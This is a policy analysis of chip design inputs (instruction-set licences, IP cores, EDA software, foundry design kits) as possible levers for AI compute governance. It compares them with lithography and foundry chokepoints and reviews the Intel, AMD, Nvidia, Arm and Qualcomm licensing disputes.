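# Chip architecture licensing and design software as levers for compute governance

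## What does it take to design an AI chip, and who owns the pieces?

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or knowledge about it, to shape who develops artificial intelligence (AI) and how. Its best-known instruments are restrictions on the export of finished AI chips and the machines that make them. But chips must first be designed, and chip designers rely on inputs that a few companies own. They need an instruction set, which specifies the commands a processor understands. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms and do nearly all their work in specialised software. A government with authority over the owners of these inputs might be able to decide who can design an advanced chip, much as a government with authority over a chip factory can decide whom the factory serves. Whether it can depends on how chips are designed and made, and on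 which parts of an AI system depend on each input.

### Why hardware attracts governments

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the usual case for governing AI through hardware. The technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, so a rule against sharing them is hard to enforce. They give four reasons why computing power is easier to govern. First, training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre with a large power supply, which is difficult to hide. Second, a seller can withhold a physical chip from a buyer. Third, officials can count chips and calculate their capabilities. Fourth, a small number of companies dominate key steps in the supply chain, including chip design, extreme-ultraviolet lithography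 (the printing of the finest circuit patterns) and fabrication.

A government could use this to find out who is building what, for instance through an international registry of AI chips or reports from cloud providers. It could also steer computing power towards projects it favours, or enforce rules directly, say by limiting how many chips a customer can network together. The nineteen authors disagree on which of these uses would be desirable, and they give reasons for caution. Controls can expose private and commercial information and concentrate power in whoever runs them. Better algorithms can get the same result from fewer chips. Any control also gives its targets a motive to smuggle or to build their own supply chain.

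This argument applies only partly to design inputs. They are at least as concentrated as the rest of the supply chain. But the argument also assumes that a chip can be kept from a buyer because it is a physical object. An instruction set is a document, a circuit block is a set of files, and design software is a program, so in this respect they resemble the data and algorithms that Sastry and colleagues call hard to control.

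### One chip from idea to server

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a useful example because the company had never made a chip before and had to obtain every input. OpenAI and Broadcom, a US firm that develops custom chips for other companies, presented it in June 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Jalapeño is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, and is designed for inference, the running of models that OpenAI has already trained elsewhere. OpenAI put the time from design to production at nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about sixteen months from the first hires in mid-2024 to the handover of the design for manufacture. Both figures are shorter than the one and a half to two years that Tom's Hardware, a news site, gives as typical for a custom chip.

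Designers first decide what the chip is for. OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres, not money, so it aimed for the most output per watt. Designers must also choose an instruction set. For a general-purpose processor (a CPU), they almost always choose an existing one, because operating systems and programs have already been written for it. *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three main candidates. The American companies Intel and AMD own x86, and the British company Arm owns the instruction set of the same name. A Swiss non-profit maintains the third, RISC-V, an open standard that anyone may implement without a fee.

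A company that designs an accelerator has more freedom, because it usually also writes the lowest layer of the software and can invent its own commands. OpenAI's engineers program Jalapeño in the company's own language, Gluon, and tune the critical routines in code close to the chip's commands. Some of those routines are about 3,000 lines long. OpenAI's coding models now write much of this code.

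Next, engineers write the logic as text in a hardware description language, stating what each part of the circuit does on every tick of the clock. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, the chip's central component is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which a model's learned parameters stay in place while the data stream through, which saves the power that moving the parameters would use. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes 64 such slices, each with its own share of the memory. OpenAI also used AI in this work, and says that doing so cut the area of the matrix engine by 10 percent. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specialised knowledge. Both companies are in the United States.

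Designers don't create every part of a modern chip from scratch. Much of it consists of circuits that every chip needs, such as those that connect it to memory or to the network, and designers license these as intellectual property (IP) cores. Pre-built blocks make the design simpler and get the chip to market sooner, according to *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma* (Kleinhans, 2022). The British company Arm sells such blocks, and the American software companies Synopsys and Cadence sell them as a second line of business. Broadcom has its own blocks and reuses the same logic across the chips it develops for different customers. Tom's Hardware lists this reuse among the ways to shorten a schedule like Jalapeño's.

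Designers combine the parts using electronic design automation (EDA) software, which simulates the circuit, turns its written description into logic gates, arranges the gates on the silicon and checks the result. Three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, took more than 75 percent of the world's EDA revenue in 2022, according to Kleinhans. Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics, is an American business that has been under German ownership since 2017. Smaller firms sell tools for single steps, but only these three cover the whole process for every type of chip. Every chip depends on EDA, but the industry is small. It took in about $13 billion in 2021, including licensed circuit blocks, while the contract chip manufacturing and factory equipment industries each took in more than $100 billion.

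At this stage the design also becomes specific to one factory process. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, gives its customers a process design kit (PDK), which contains the confidential rules, device models and data files for one manufacturing process. The rules specify, for example, how close together two wires may run, and the models let the software predict how fast a transistor made on that process will switch. Jalapeño needs two kits because its foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the main compute die on a process called N3P and a smaller input-output die on a sister process, N3E. EDA suppliers work with the foundry well in advance to build each new kit into their tools. Design software and foundry data are therefore useful mainly together, and moving to another foundry means redoing a large part of the physical design.

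OpenAI reached tape-out, the handover of the finished design to the foundry, in November 2025. Mistakes are expensive after that because the foundry makes patterned masks from the design files, and any correction to the circuit requires new masks and months of waiting. Designers reduce the risk by simulating the chip first, and OpenAI's own simulator predicts the real chip's performance to within 5 percent. Some revision is still normal, and by August 2026 a second version with about 25 percent more performance per watt was already in the factory.

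TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines from ASML, in the Netherlands. Kleinhans reports that ASML and its roughly 5,000 suppliers, including the German firms ZEISS for lenses and TRUMPF for lasers, spent most of two decades developing the most advanced type. In the next step, packaging, TSMC's CoWoS method mounts the dies and stacks of fast memory side by side on a common base. Shan and colleagues think the memory probably comes from Samsung, in South Korea. Celestica, a Canadian company, builds the servers, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to have the first ones in use by the end of the year. According to Shan and colleagues' schedule, most of the output will come only in late 2027.

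Almost everything that went into Jalapeño before tape-out came from companies in the United States, though Arm, the main exception, is based elsewhere. Most of what came after tape-out is in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany. Most owners of design inputs are therefore already subject to US law, but the US government must persuade allies before it can cut off access to the machines and much of the manufacturing. The foundry's process design kit is the large exception among design inputs, because designers use it in California but TSMC controls it from Taiwan.

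### Specification, design, product

A processor described as "Arm" may contain cores that Arm designed, or it may only run software written for Arm's instruction set. Arguments about restricting chip architectures often go wrong by confusing the two. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, has CPUs of both kinds. Its Grace CPU has 72 Neoverse V2 cores, which Arm designed and licenses to other companies. Grace's successor, Vera, also runs software written for Arm's instruction set, but its 88 Olympus cores are NVIDIA's own design.

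The instruction set is a specification that defines what each command does, such as adding two numbers and storing the sum in a given place, and how to write the command in ones and zeros. The microarchitecture is the way a particular processor's circuits are organised to carry out those commands. Arm's specification leaves the microarchitecture to the designer. Kyle Aubrey, a director of technical marketing at NVIDIA, lists what changed between the two chips. For instance, an Olympus core has twice the fast local memory of a Neoverse V2 core and can run two streams of work at once by physically dividing its resources between them. The main versions of Linux run on Vera without modification because the commands are the same.

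An IP core is a product, a fully designed microarchitecture licensed as files that are ready to go into a larger chip. Neoverse V2 is an IP core. Olympus is also a microarchitecture, but NVIDIA uses it in its own chips.

The effect of a refusal depends on what the owner withholds. If a company cannot license a core, a strong design team can develop a replacement with enough time and money, as NVIDIA did when it replaced Arm's cores with its own. Losing permission to use the instruction set is more serious, because the company also loses the software that goes with it, and better engineers cannot make up for that. NVIDIA therefore still needs Arm's consent for Vera, in the form of an architecture licence, which lets a company design its own processor for someone else's instruction set. RISC-V removes the need for that consent, but a company that designs a good RISC-V processor may still keep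 the design to itself or charge others for it.

### What the instruction set governs in an AI server

An AI server contains two kinds of processor. The host processor is a CPU that runs the operating system, loads data and hands out work. The accelerator does the arithmetic, which for an AI model is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The Jalapeño racks use AMD's x86 processors as hosts, one for every four accelerators. NVIDIA's flagship rack has 36 Vera CPUs for 72 Rubin accelerators, which are graphics processing units (GPUs).

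The host's instruction set has little to do with the arithmetic done on the GPU, as the way a program is compiled shows. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* uses the example of a short program that adds two lists of numbers. NVIDIA's compiler splits the program's text in two. An ordinary host compiler turns the part that starts the job into x86 or Arm instructions. A separate GPU compiler translates the part that does the adding into PTX, a set of instructions for an imaginary NVIDIA processor. A further step turns the PTX into the native instructions of a specific GPU.

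NVIDIA alone owns those native commands, and it changes them between generations. Software compiled to native commands for an Ampere GPU will not run on the Hopper generation that followed. Customers hardly notice, because a program can include its PTX version, which NVIDIA's driver translates for the newer chip. The company documents PTX in detail but publishes much less about the native layer. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, a guide for programmers who write open-source graphics drivers, can point them only to a brief description of most hardware instructions. NVIDIA does not license these commands from an outside company such as Arm or Intel, so there is no licence that a government could order withdrawn. Analysts at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describe in-house instruction sets as typical for specialised AI chips, including AMD's.

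Accelerators do contain some processors with a public instruction set, small controllers that manage functions such as power, security and memory. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) puts their number at 10 to 40 per NVIDIA chip. One sits at the top of the GPU and converts the host's general requests into detailed hardware settings. The GPU could not work without such controllers, but NVIDIA did not depend on any particular supplier for them. Until it began to move to RISC-V in 2016, it used its own controller, Falcon, and it estimates that it shipped about three billion of those.

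The host CPU is nearly as easy to replace. NVIDIA sells one of its Rubin systems with either Arm-compatible Vera CPUs or x86 boards. In July 2025 it also announced that CUDA, its programming platform for GPUs, would support RISC-V hosts, although Tom's Hardware wrote at the time that hardly anyone expected RISC-V in the largest data centres soon. Designers are also trying to give the host less work. Jalapeño's software runs the whole loop that generates a model's answer on the accelerator, so the CPU is seldom involved.

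So a restriction on Arm or x86 would affect the processors that support an AI chip, but not the chip's main arithmetic. The division between control and arithmetic is not always clean, however. In a smaller NVIDIA accelerator for embedded systems, a RISC-V processor with a wide vector unit computes most layers of a neural network, and only the matrix multiplication runs on separate hardware. More importantly, AI work now uses more CPU time than it did. AI agents use CPUs to run programs, search files and call other software. Much of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in simulated environments, also runs on CPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) describes a rack that NVIDIA sells for these purposes, with 256 Vera CPUs and no GPUs. NVIDIA says such a rack can run more than 22,500 of these environments at once. A lack of good CPUs would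 therefore hold a developer back more in 2026 than a few years earlier, but several companies sell them, under more than one instruction set.

### The vocabulary of US export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces American export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Suppose an American company designs a data-centre GPU, TSMC makes it in Taiwan and a firm in China wants to buy it. The chip's export control classification number (ECCN) determines which controls apply to that kind of product. If the buyer is on the Entity List, a US list of restricted organisations, the seller needs a licence, which BIS often refuses, even if other customers in the same country could buy the chip without one. These controls can apply even if the chip never enters the United States, because the foreign direct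 product rule extends them to goods that companies make abroad with American technology or software. Using American design software can therefore bring a foreign-made chip under US controls. BIS can also send the seller an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company without a published general rule.

BIS used these powers to restrict exports of AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later. According to CSET, these measures mainly restricted hardware and covered chip architectures only in narrow circumstances. But in 2022 BIS also restricted exports of some design software, namely EDA tools for gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers need for features smaller than three nanometres.

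## What makes one step in the supply chain a usable chokepoint?

A chokepoint is a supply-chain input so concentrated and hard to replace that whoever controls it can stop others from producing. The number of suppliers alone doesn't show how much production a cutoff would stop. Three companies dominate chip design software, but a company that loses access to it can still order more copies of every chip it has already designed. Only one company sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and a chipmaker without them cannot make the most advanced chips, whoever designed them.

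### Hubs, and who has authority over them

Much of the thinking about chokepoints goes back to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a political science paper that argues that global economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Newcomers join the hub with the most members because they can reach everyone else there, and eventually it becomes impractical for any member to leave on its own. Businesses build these hubs to save money, but a government with authority over one can later use it against other countries.

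Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, and by 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions. A government can use such a hub to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The government needs legal authority over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States could exclude a country's banks only with European help. The large internet companies were American, and US agencies collected enormous amounts of data from them, but the US government had no legal means of ordering those companies to cut a country off.

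The hub for lithography, like SWIFT, is in an allied country, while the main suppliers of design software are already subject to US law. On legal authority alone, design software is therefore a better chokepoint than lithography.

However, the theory fits bank messages better than chips. A chipmaker that loses a supplier still has its machines, files and finished chips, while a bank that loses access to SWIFT has no stock of messages to use. Farrell and Newman acknowledge other limits. Oil has too many sellers for anyone to control the market through a single hub, and a country that fears exclusion may build an alternative. Their example is ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. After the United States cut it off from American suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips.

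### Why market share misleads

Kleinhans describes the perfect chokepoint as an indispensable product, controlled by very few companies, ideally one, in a market that is hard to enter. Officials often judge chokepoints by market share alone. Dallas warns in *Rethinking Export Controls* that they may then rely on "mirage" chokepoints and overestimate how much pressure they can apply.

US restrictions hurt the Chinese chip designer Huawei more than SMIC, China's leading foundry, even though American suppliers had similar market shares in products that each company needed. They held about 90 percent of the market for chip design software, which Huawei needed, and for several types of machine that deposit thin films of material on a wafer, which SMIC needed. Huawei used its software under short-term licences, and the suppliers could end its access at once. Its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021.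 SMIC already had its machines in its factories. Its revenue more than doubled between the third quarters of 2019 and 2022, partly because Huawei and other restricted companies now needed a Chinese foundry. In September 2023 Huawei presented a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made on equipment also used for much older kinds of chip.

We can't tell from this comparison how much of Huawei's loss came from losing design software, because Huawei also lost access to foreign foundries and to its phone operating system, and SMIC had help from the state. But the suppliers could end a software licence at once and could not remove an installed machine, a difference that market share doesn't measure.

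Dallas adds that a high market share matters only if the target needs the product to reach its goals. The target may be able to redesign its own product so that it doesn't need the supplier's, or reach its goals another way. Huawei, for instance, put more effort into cloud computing and car software, where it depended less on outside suppliers.

Taken together, these arguments suggest seven tests for a proposed chokepoint:

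1. How many companies can supply the input at the quality the target needs?
2. How long would the target take to replace it, or to find a way of doing without it, at commercial scale?
3. Can someone copy the input without its owner's help?
4. Does the stock that the target already holds keep working after the cut-off?
5. Can the owner or a government detect who is using the input?
6. Whose law applies to the owner?
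7. What does the restriction cost the country that imposes it, and that country's companies and allies?

The answers do not average out. If anyone can copy an input, it hardly matters that only one company sells it.

### The benchmark: lithography machines

The EUV machine comes closest to a perfect chokepoint. ASML is the only supplier, and its most advanced model costs about $380 million, according to TechPowerUp. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, as Low, Turner and Dean (2026) report in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to block a sale to SMIC. No EUV machine has entered China since, so China has no stock to fall back on.

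Stolen documents are not enough to reproduce chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a Dutch newspaper report that an employee who had stolen chip-equipment secrets went to work for Huawei. Huawei would still need someone to make the lenses, lasers and thousands of other parts to the same standard.

China would need a long time to replace foreign EUV machines, though nobody knows how long. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its components were made in China. The prototype produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), and the company promises a commercial version in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that this performance is far below what commercial production requires,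 and that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within a decade. Some of these experts think such announcements are partly meant to attract funding or to convince Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but commercial chip production with them began only in 2019. Low and colleagues use this history to derive a baseline of the late 2030s for large-scale Chinese production with Chinese EUV machines. One company's history is limited evidence for a forecast. Chinese engineers have strong state support and know which technical route worked, but they start with a different and less developed set of suppliers. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects China to have "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. His estimate may be consistent with the later date, since ASML's tools spent thirteen years at roughly that stage.

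Companies that own these machines still depend on ASML to service and upgrade them. ASML reports that this work brought in €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025. Regular service visits also make it hard to hide a machine or move it to another factory unnoticed.

The cost to the restricting side has so far been bearable, partly because ASML could keep selling older machines to China. Chinese customers took 41 percent of its systems in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Slashdot puts China's share of ASML's sales at about 20 percent for 2026. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that customers keep raising their forecasts, although the company had already planned to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027. With more orders than it can fill at present, ASML loses little by refusing one customer, but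 it would lose more in a slump.

ASML also dominates the market for immersion machines, the best of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which focus light through a layer of water. Its share is 98.7 percent, almost as high as its share of the EUV market. But Low and colleagues count about 180 DUV machines of all kinds that China imported between 2021 and 2024, and Chinese companies can still buy one immersion model. Chinese foundries can make 7-nanometre chips with immersion machines by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, though this is slower and more expensive than using EUV.

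Chinese manufacturers are also further along with DUV. By July 2026, a Shanghai company had delivered its first five immersion machines to factories for testing, according to *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's output of five lithography machines a year with ASML's 130. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, aims to stop the remaining immersion sales and would also ban servicing DUV machines already in China. The servicing ban may matter more because it would affect machines China has already bought.

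### The benchmark: leading-edge foundries

TSMC's customers receive chips but not the means to make more of them. TSMC can therefore cut off a customer from the next wafer onwards, whereas ASML cannot stop a customer from using a machine it has already delivered. TSMC's main competitors at the leading edge are Samsung and Intel. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips, while China's most advanced production is still at 7 nanometres, according to Low and colleagues. Copying TSMC's files would not be enough for a rival to match it, because the rival would also need the machines and years of trial and error in using them.

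A foundry is also well placed to detect use because it receives the design and knows who placed the order, although the real buyer may hide behind another company. TSMC is subject to Taiwanese law, but the US government restricted it indirectly. In August 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign foundries from making chips for Huawei with American tools.

In this case, the target stockpiles finished chips. CSIS reports that Huawei had stockpiled enough American chips to last several years before the US government closed the gaps in its rules. The stockpile gave Huawei time, but each chip can go into only one product.

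The foundry restriction had the unexpected effect of building up a competitor to TSMC, because Huawei's orders helped SMIC grow. Chinese customers usually accounted for around 40 percent of SMIC's sales before the restrictions and more than 80 percent afterwards, according to Dallas. SMIC's more advanced chips grew from about 5 percent of its sales to as much as 30 percent. Its engineers could thus practice making difficult chips on paid orders that would earlier have gone to TSMC.

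### One design, many chips

A company designs a chip once and can then have it manufactured many times. Restricting design inputs therefore limits the number of designs, while restricting manufacturing limits the number of chips.

Suppose a company tapes out an AI accelerator in June and a government cuts off its design software in July. The company wants a million copies. If each wafer yields 50 good chips, the foundry needs 20,000 wafers. The cut-off does not reduce that number by a single wafer, because the foundry already has the finished design. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative except for the speed of the machine below.)

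Suppose instead that the design software is available but the foundry lacks one EUV machine. ASML's management told investors that the model making up most of its recent EUV sales exposes 220 wafers an hour, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. A machine running 500 hours a month would make 110,000 exposures. If each wafer needs 20 exposures, one per layer, that is enough for 5,500 finished wafers a month, or 275,000 chips at 50 per wafer. If lithography limits the factory's output, the missing machine reduces output by more than a million chips every four months, and a second missing machine doubles the loss.

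The loss from a design restriction comes later. If the company would have had a successor chip with twice the performance after two years, but lacks the software to design it, it has to keep making the old chip. From then on, each chip does half the work its successor would have done. The company can compensate by ordering twice as many chips and paying for roughly twice the electricity, but only if a foundry has the capacity. A design restriction therefore hurts most where chips are already scarce, as they are for Chinese AI developers that depend on SMIC.

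Evasion also weakens controls on chipmaking machines less than controls on designs. Each smuggled machine adds a fixed number of wafers a month, so a government that stops nine out of ten machines prevents most of the production they would have added. But a single design that gets past the restrictions can be used to make a million chips, so a government would have to stop almost every good design or control the foundries as well.

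The asymmetry has limits on both sides. A company that loses its foundry needs design software again to move the chip to another one, and may also need it to correct faults in a first version. A missing lithography machine also does not reduce the chip supply immediately. More than a year passes between the delivery of a machine and the sale of chips from a new production line, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

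### How long does a restriction delay its target?

In the simplest model, the delay equals the time the target needs to replace the input, minus the remaining useful life of its existing stock. If the stock lasts longer than the replacement takes, the delay is zero. The lithography replacement times in the following table roughly match the forecasts of Low and colleagues, counted from 2026. The other figures are illustrative.

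| Input withheld | Replacement time (years) | Useful life of stock (years) | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, none in stock | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Immersion DUV machines, servicing continues | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Immersion DUV machines, servicing ends | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Design software, shortly after a tape-out | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The six years for design software include one year to design a new chip with the replacement tools. The stock is the last finished design, which stays competitive for three years. If the cut-off came just before tape-out, there would be no such design to use, and the delay would be close to six years. For the DUV machines, ending servicing raises the delay from zero to six years, although ASML's market share is the same in both rows.

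A restriction can still hurt when the delay is zero, because existing stock can maintain production but not expand it. A foundry with well-serviced DUV machines can make as many chips next year as it did this year, but it needs more machines if its customers want three times as many. The model also treats replacement as a single event, while real substitutes arrive in stages and may be worse or more expensive, like SMIC's 7-nanometre chips.

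A more serious problem is that both numbers change once the target expects a restriction. According to CSIS, Chinese chipmakers bought so much equipment in advance that the heads of ASML and ASM, another equipment maker, said in July 2024 that these customers were struggling to absorb it. Each such purchase makes the stock last longer. The target can also start looking for substitutes early. In 2019, before any significant US export controls applied to it, the Chinese memory maker YMTC started a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full time.

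Restrictions do not always speed up replacement. The Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal by 2006, long before the current controls. A 2015 plan called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020. In 2023 Chinese suppliers still provided only about 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China. Since October 2022 the controls have also slowed Chinese equipment makers by depriving them of American parts and advice. CSIS concludes that a product's technical difficulty predicts China's progress better than the presence of controls does. If so, a government considering a restriction on design software should first ask how hard the software is to write, and only then how strongly the restriction would motivate Chinese companies to write it.

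Finally, delays from several restrictions overlap if the target can work on replacements at the same time. For a target that needs both EUV machines and design software, the table then gives a total delay of 12 years, not 15. US controls on design software for the most advanced transistors therefore add little delay for a Chinese company that can use only Chinese foundries, until those foundries can manufacture such designs. But for a company that can still order from TSMC, the software may be the only thing missing.

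## How much control does the owner of an instruction set have over its licensees?

An instruction set is among the easiest design inputs to copy. Intel and Arm publish manuals that describe every command, and a capable team of engineers can build a compatible processor from them. The owner can stop such a team only by going to court or withholding unpublished technical help. Intel and Arm have tried both against companies that already had licences. The licensee gave up its product in only one of the four main disputes, though in another the licensee lost several years.

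### What the owner can own

Patents are the strongest protection against a company that builds a compatible processor from scratch, because they cover a method even if another company invents it independently. A single patent can be enough to keep a competitor out. In the late 1990s the American company Lexra sold cores that ran software written for MIPS, then a popular instruction set. Lexra left out four instructions for handling data that straddle a memory boundary, because MIPS Technologies had patented the method. MIPS Technologies sued anyway, arguing that a Lexra processor infringed the patent when software did the same job in several steps. The companies settled in 2001, and Lexra stopped selling cores.

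Patents usually expire twenty years after filing. Those covering the x86 instructions of the 1990s have expired, so anyone may now build a processor that runs software from that time. But current software uses later instructions, and Intel keeps adding more. In 2017, Intel said it held more than 1,600 patents on ways of implementing its instruction set.

Copyright covers the text of the manuals, the test programs and the microcode, the small built-in programs that break complicated commands into simpler steps. In 1989 a federal court in California held that copyright could protect Intel's microcode, but that the Japanese company NEC had not infringed by writing its own for a compatible chip. It is less settled whether copyright can protect the list of commands itself. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that Google's copying of a programming interface was fair use and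 left open whether copyright covered the interface at all.

A trademark restricts only what a company may call its product. Intel lost that protection for the name "386" in 1991, when a court found the number too generic. It named a later processor Pentium. Arm's first suit against Qualcomm also involved trademark rights (Montgomery, 2024, *Split Del. Jury Clears Qualcomm In Arm Ltd. Chip Fight*).

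Finally, the owner can withhold confidential material without first going to court. This material includes compliance tests, corrections to them, early drafts of the next version of the instruction set, and the design files of the owner's own cores.

### Core licences and architecture licences

The two main kinds of licence Arm sells are the core licence, named a technology licence agreement (TLA) in its contracts, and the architecture licence, named an architecture licence agreement (ALA). Qualcomm, a leading American designer of phone chips, has both.

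| | Core licence | Architecture licence |
|---|---|---|
| What the licensee gets | Files for a finished core | The right to implement the specification, with tests |
| What it may design | A chip around the core | Its own cores |
| Who finds errors in the core | Mostly the owner | The licensee, using the owner's tests |
| Typical payment | An up-front fee and a higher royalty per chip | A larger up-front fee and a lower royalty per chip |
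| If the owner stops cooperating | No new cores | The licensee can keep designing, without new versions or tests |

The royalty is usually a percentage of the chip's price or a fixed sum per chip. It is lower under an architecture licence because the licensee does the design work, so Arm loses income when a large customer moves from Arm's cores to its own.

Architecture licences are normally secret, but the Qualcomm litigation made parts of two public. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) by Noreika, the federal judge who heard the case in Delaware, describes their main terms. Qualcomm's licence, from May 2013, gives it a worldwide, non-exclusive right to use Arm's technology to design compliant cores or have others design them. The start-up Nuvia signed a similar licence in September 2019, which it could not transfer to a buyer of the company without Arm's consent. After a material breach, each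 side had to return or destroy certain technology it had received from the other.

The length of a licence and the version it covers matter as much as these clauses. In internal messages, Arm distinguished between Qualcomm's rights to version 8 of the architecture and its rights to version 9. A company with a valid licence for an old version may still be unable to run new software well. Apple has secured its rights for longer than most licensees. Arm disclosed in 2023 that its agreement with Apple extends beyond 2040.

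For x86, Intel and AMD have a cross-licence that lets each company use the other's patents. Intel created x86, but AMD designed the 64-bit extension that both now use, so either company would have great difficulty selling a current x86 processor without the other's permission.

### Intel and AMD

AMD got into x86 because IBM wanted a second supplier for the processor in its personal computer. In February 1982 Intel and AMD signed a ten-year agreement that let each company make products the other had developed, in exchange for letting the other make some of its own. A few years later Intel decided to be the only manufacturer of its next major processor, the 386, and kept the technical information from AMD.

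AMD took the matter to arbitration in 1987. During the case, it reverse-engineered Intel's 386 chip and began selling its own version in 1991, more than five years after Intel introduced the original. In 1992 the arbitrator decided that Intel had breached its duty to deal in good faith. He awarded AMD $10 million plus interest and a permanent, royalty-free licence to any Intel intellectual property in AMD's 386. Intel objected that an arbitrator could not grant rights that the contract didn't contain, but the Supreme Court of California upheld the award in December 1994.

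AMD therefore won more than its contract had promised, but so late that Intel was already selling the Pentium, two generations after the 386. Intel could not keep AMD out of the market, but because it refused to cooperate, it had the 386 market to itself during the chip's most profitable years. The two companies settled their remaining disputes in 1995 and moved to patent cross-licences.

Intel and AMD next disputed whether their cross-licence covered the company that took over AMD's factories. In March 2009 AMD moved the factories into GlobalFoundries, a separate company that it owned together with an investment company of the Abu Dhabi government. The cross-licence, which dated from 2001, extended to each company's subsidiaries. Intel argued that GlobalFoundries was not a subsidiary, and gave AMD 60 days to correct the alleged breach or lose its rights under the licence. AMD replied that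 this threat was itself a breach, which entitled AMD to end Intel's licence and keep its own.

Neither company carried out its threat. In November 2009 Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion, and they signed a new cross-licence that let AMD use outside factories. AMD also dropped its antitrust suits, in which it had accused Intel of rewarding computer makers for avoiding AMD's chips. That May, the European Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion for similar conduct. Since the payment settled both the licensing dispute and the antitrust suits, we can't tell how much of it reflected the weakness of Intel's licensing claim.

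The 2009 agreement between Intel and AMD ends automatically if either company comes under new ownership, so anyone who wants to buy one must expect to negotiate with the other.

### Intel and Nvidia

Nvidia's dispute with Intel was about chipsets, the chips that connect a processor to memory and other devices. A 2004 agreement let Nvidia make chipsets for Intel's processors in exchange for access to Nvidia's patents. In 2008 Intel introduced processors with a built-in memory controller. In February 2009 it asked a Delaware court to rule that Nvidia's licence did not cover chipsets for the new design. Nvidia countersued and tried to end Intel's rights to its graphics patents.

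Nvidia stopped developing chipsets for Intel's new processors while the case was pending. In January 2011 Intel agreed to pay Nvidia $1.5 billion in instalments for a new cross-licence. The licence excluded x86 processors and chipsets for Intel's newer processors, and Nvidia never returned to the chipset market.

Although Nvidia received the money, Intel got the outcome it had asked the court for. Intel had changed the technical design of its own product and the old licence no longer covered it, so Intel did not have to terminate anything. Nvidia still lacks the right to design x86 processors. When it wanted custom x86 processors for its AI systems, it arranged in September 2025 for Intel to build them.

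### Arm, Nuvia and the first Qualcomm trial

In January 2021, Qualcomm announced that it would buy Nuvia, a company led by former Apple engineers that was designing Arm-compatible server processors. It completed the purchase that March for about $1.4 billion. Qualcomm wanted to replace the cores it licensed from Arm with its own, especially in laptops.

Qualcomm and Nuvia both had architecture licences, but at very different prices. Nuvia's royalty rates were "many multiples" of Qualcomm's, according to documents shown to the jury and reported in Cyprus Mail's *Arm CEO downplays ambitions to make its own chip in Qualcomm case* (2024). Arm estimated internally that the acquisition might cost it $50 million in revenue. It offered to let Qualcomm take over Nuvia's designs if Qualcomm also accepted Nuvia's terms, including the royalty rates, but Qualcomm refused. Licensors routinely agree to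 such transfers, according to xpu.pub's *Arm vs Qualcomm, Day 1* (2024), by a chip analyst who had sided with Qualcomm before the trial.

In February 2022 Arm gave notice that it would terminate Nuvia's licence from 1 March, and in August it sued. Qualcomm (2026) reports in a quarterly filing that, besides money, Arm wanted the court to make Qualcomm stop using and destroy all technology developed under Nuvia's licence. Arm said this included the Oryon cores in Qualcomm's new processors. In *Arm, Qualcomm lawyers grill ex-Apple exec in chip design battle*, Hals reported that the December 2024 trial put Qualcomm's whole laptop business at risk, and described the central question as who owns the intellectual property that a licensee builds on top of Arm's architecture.

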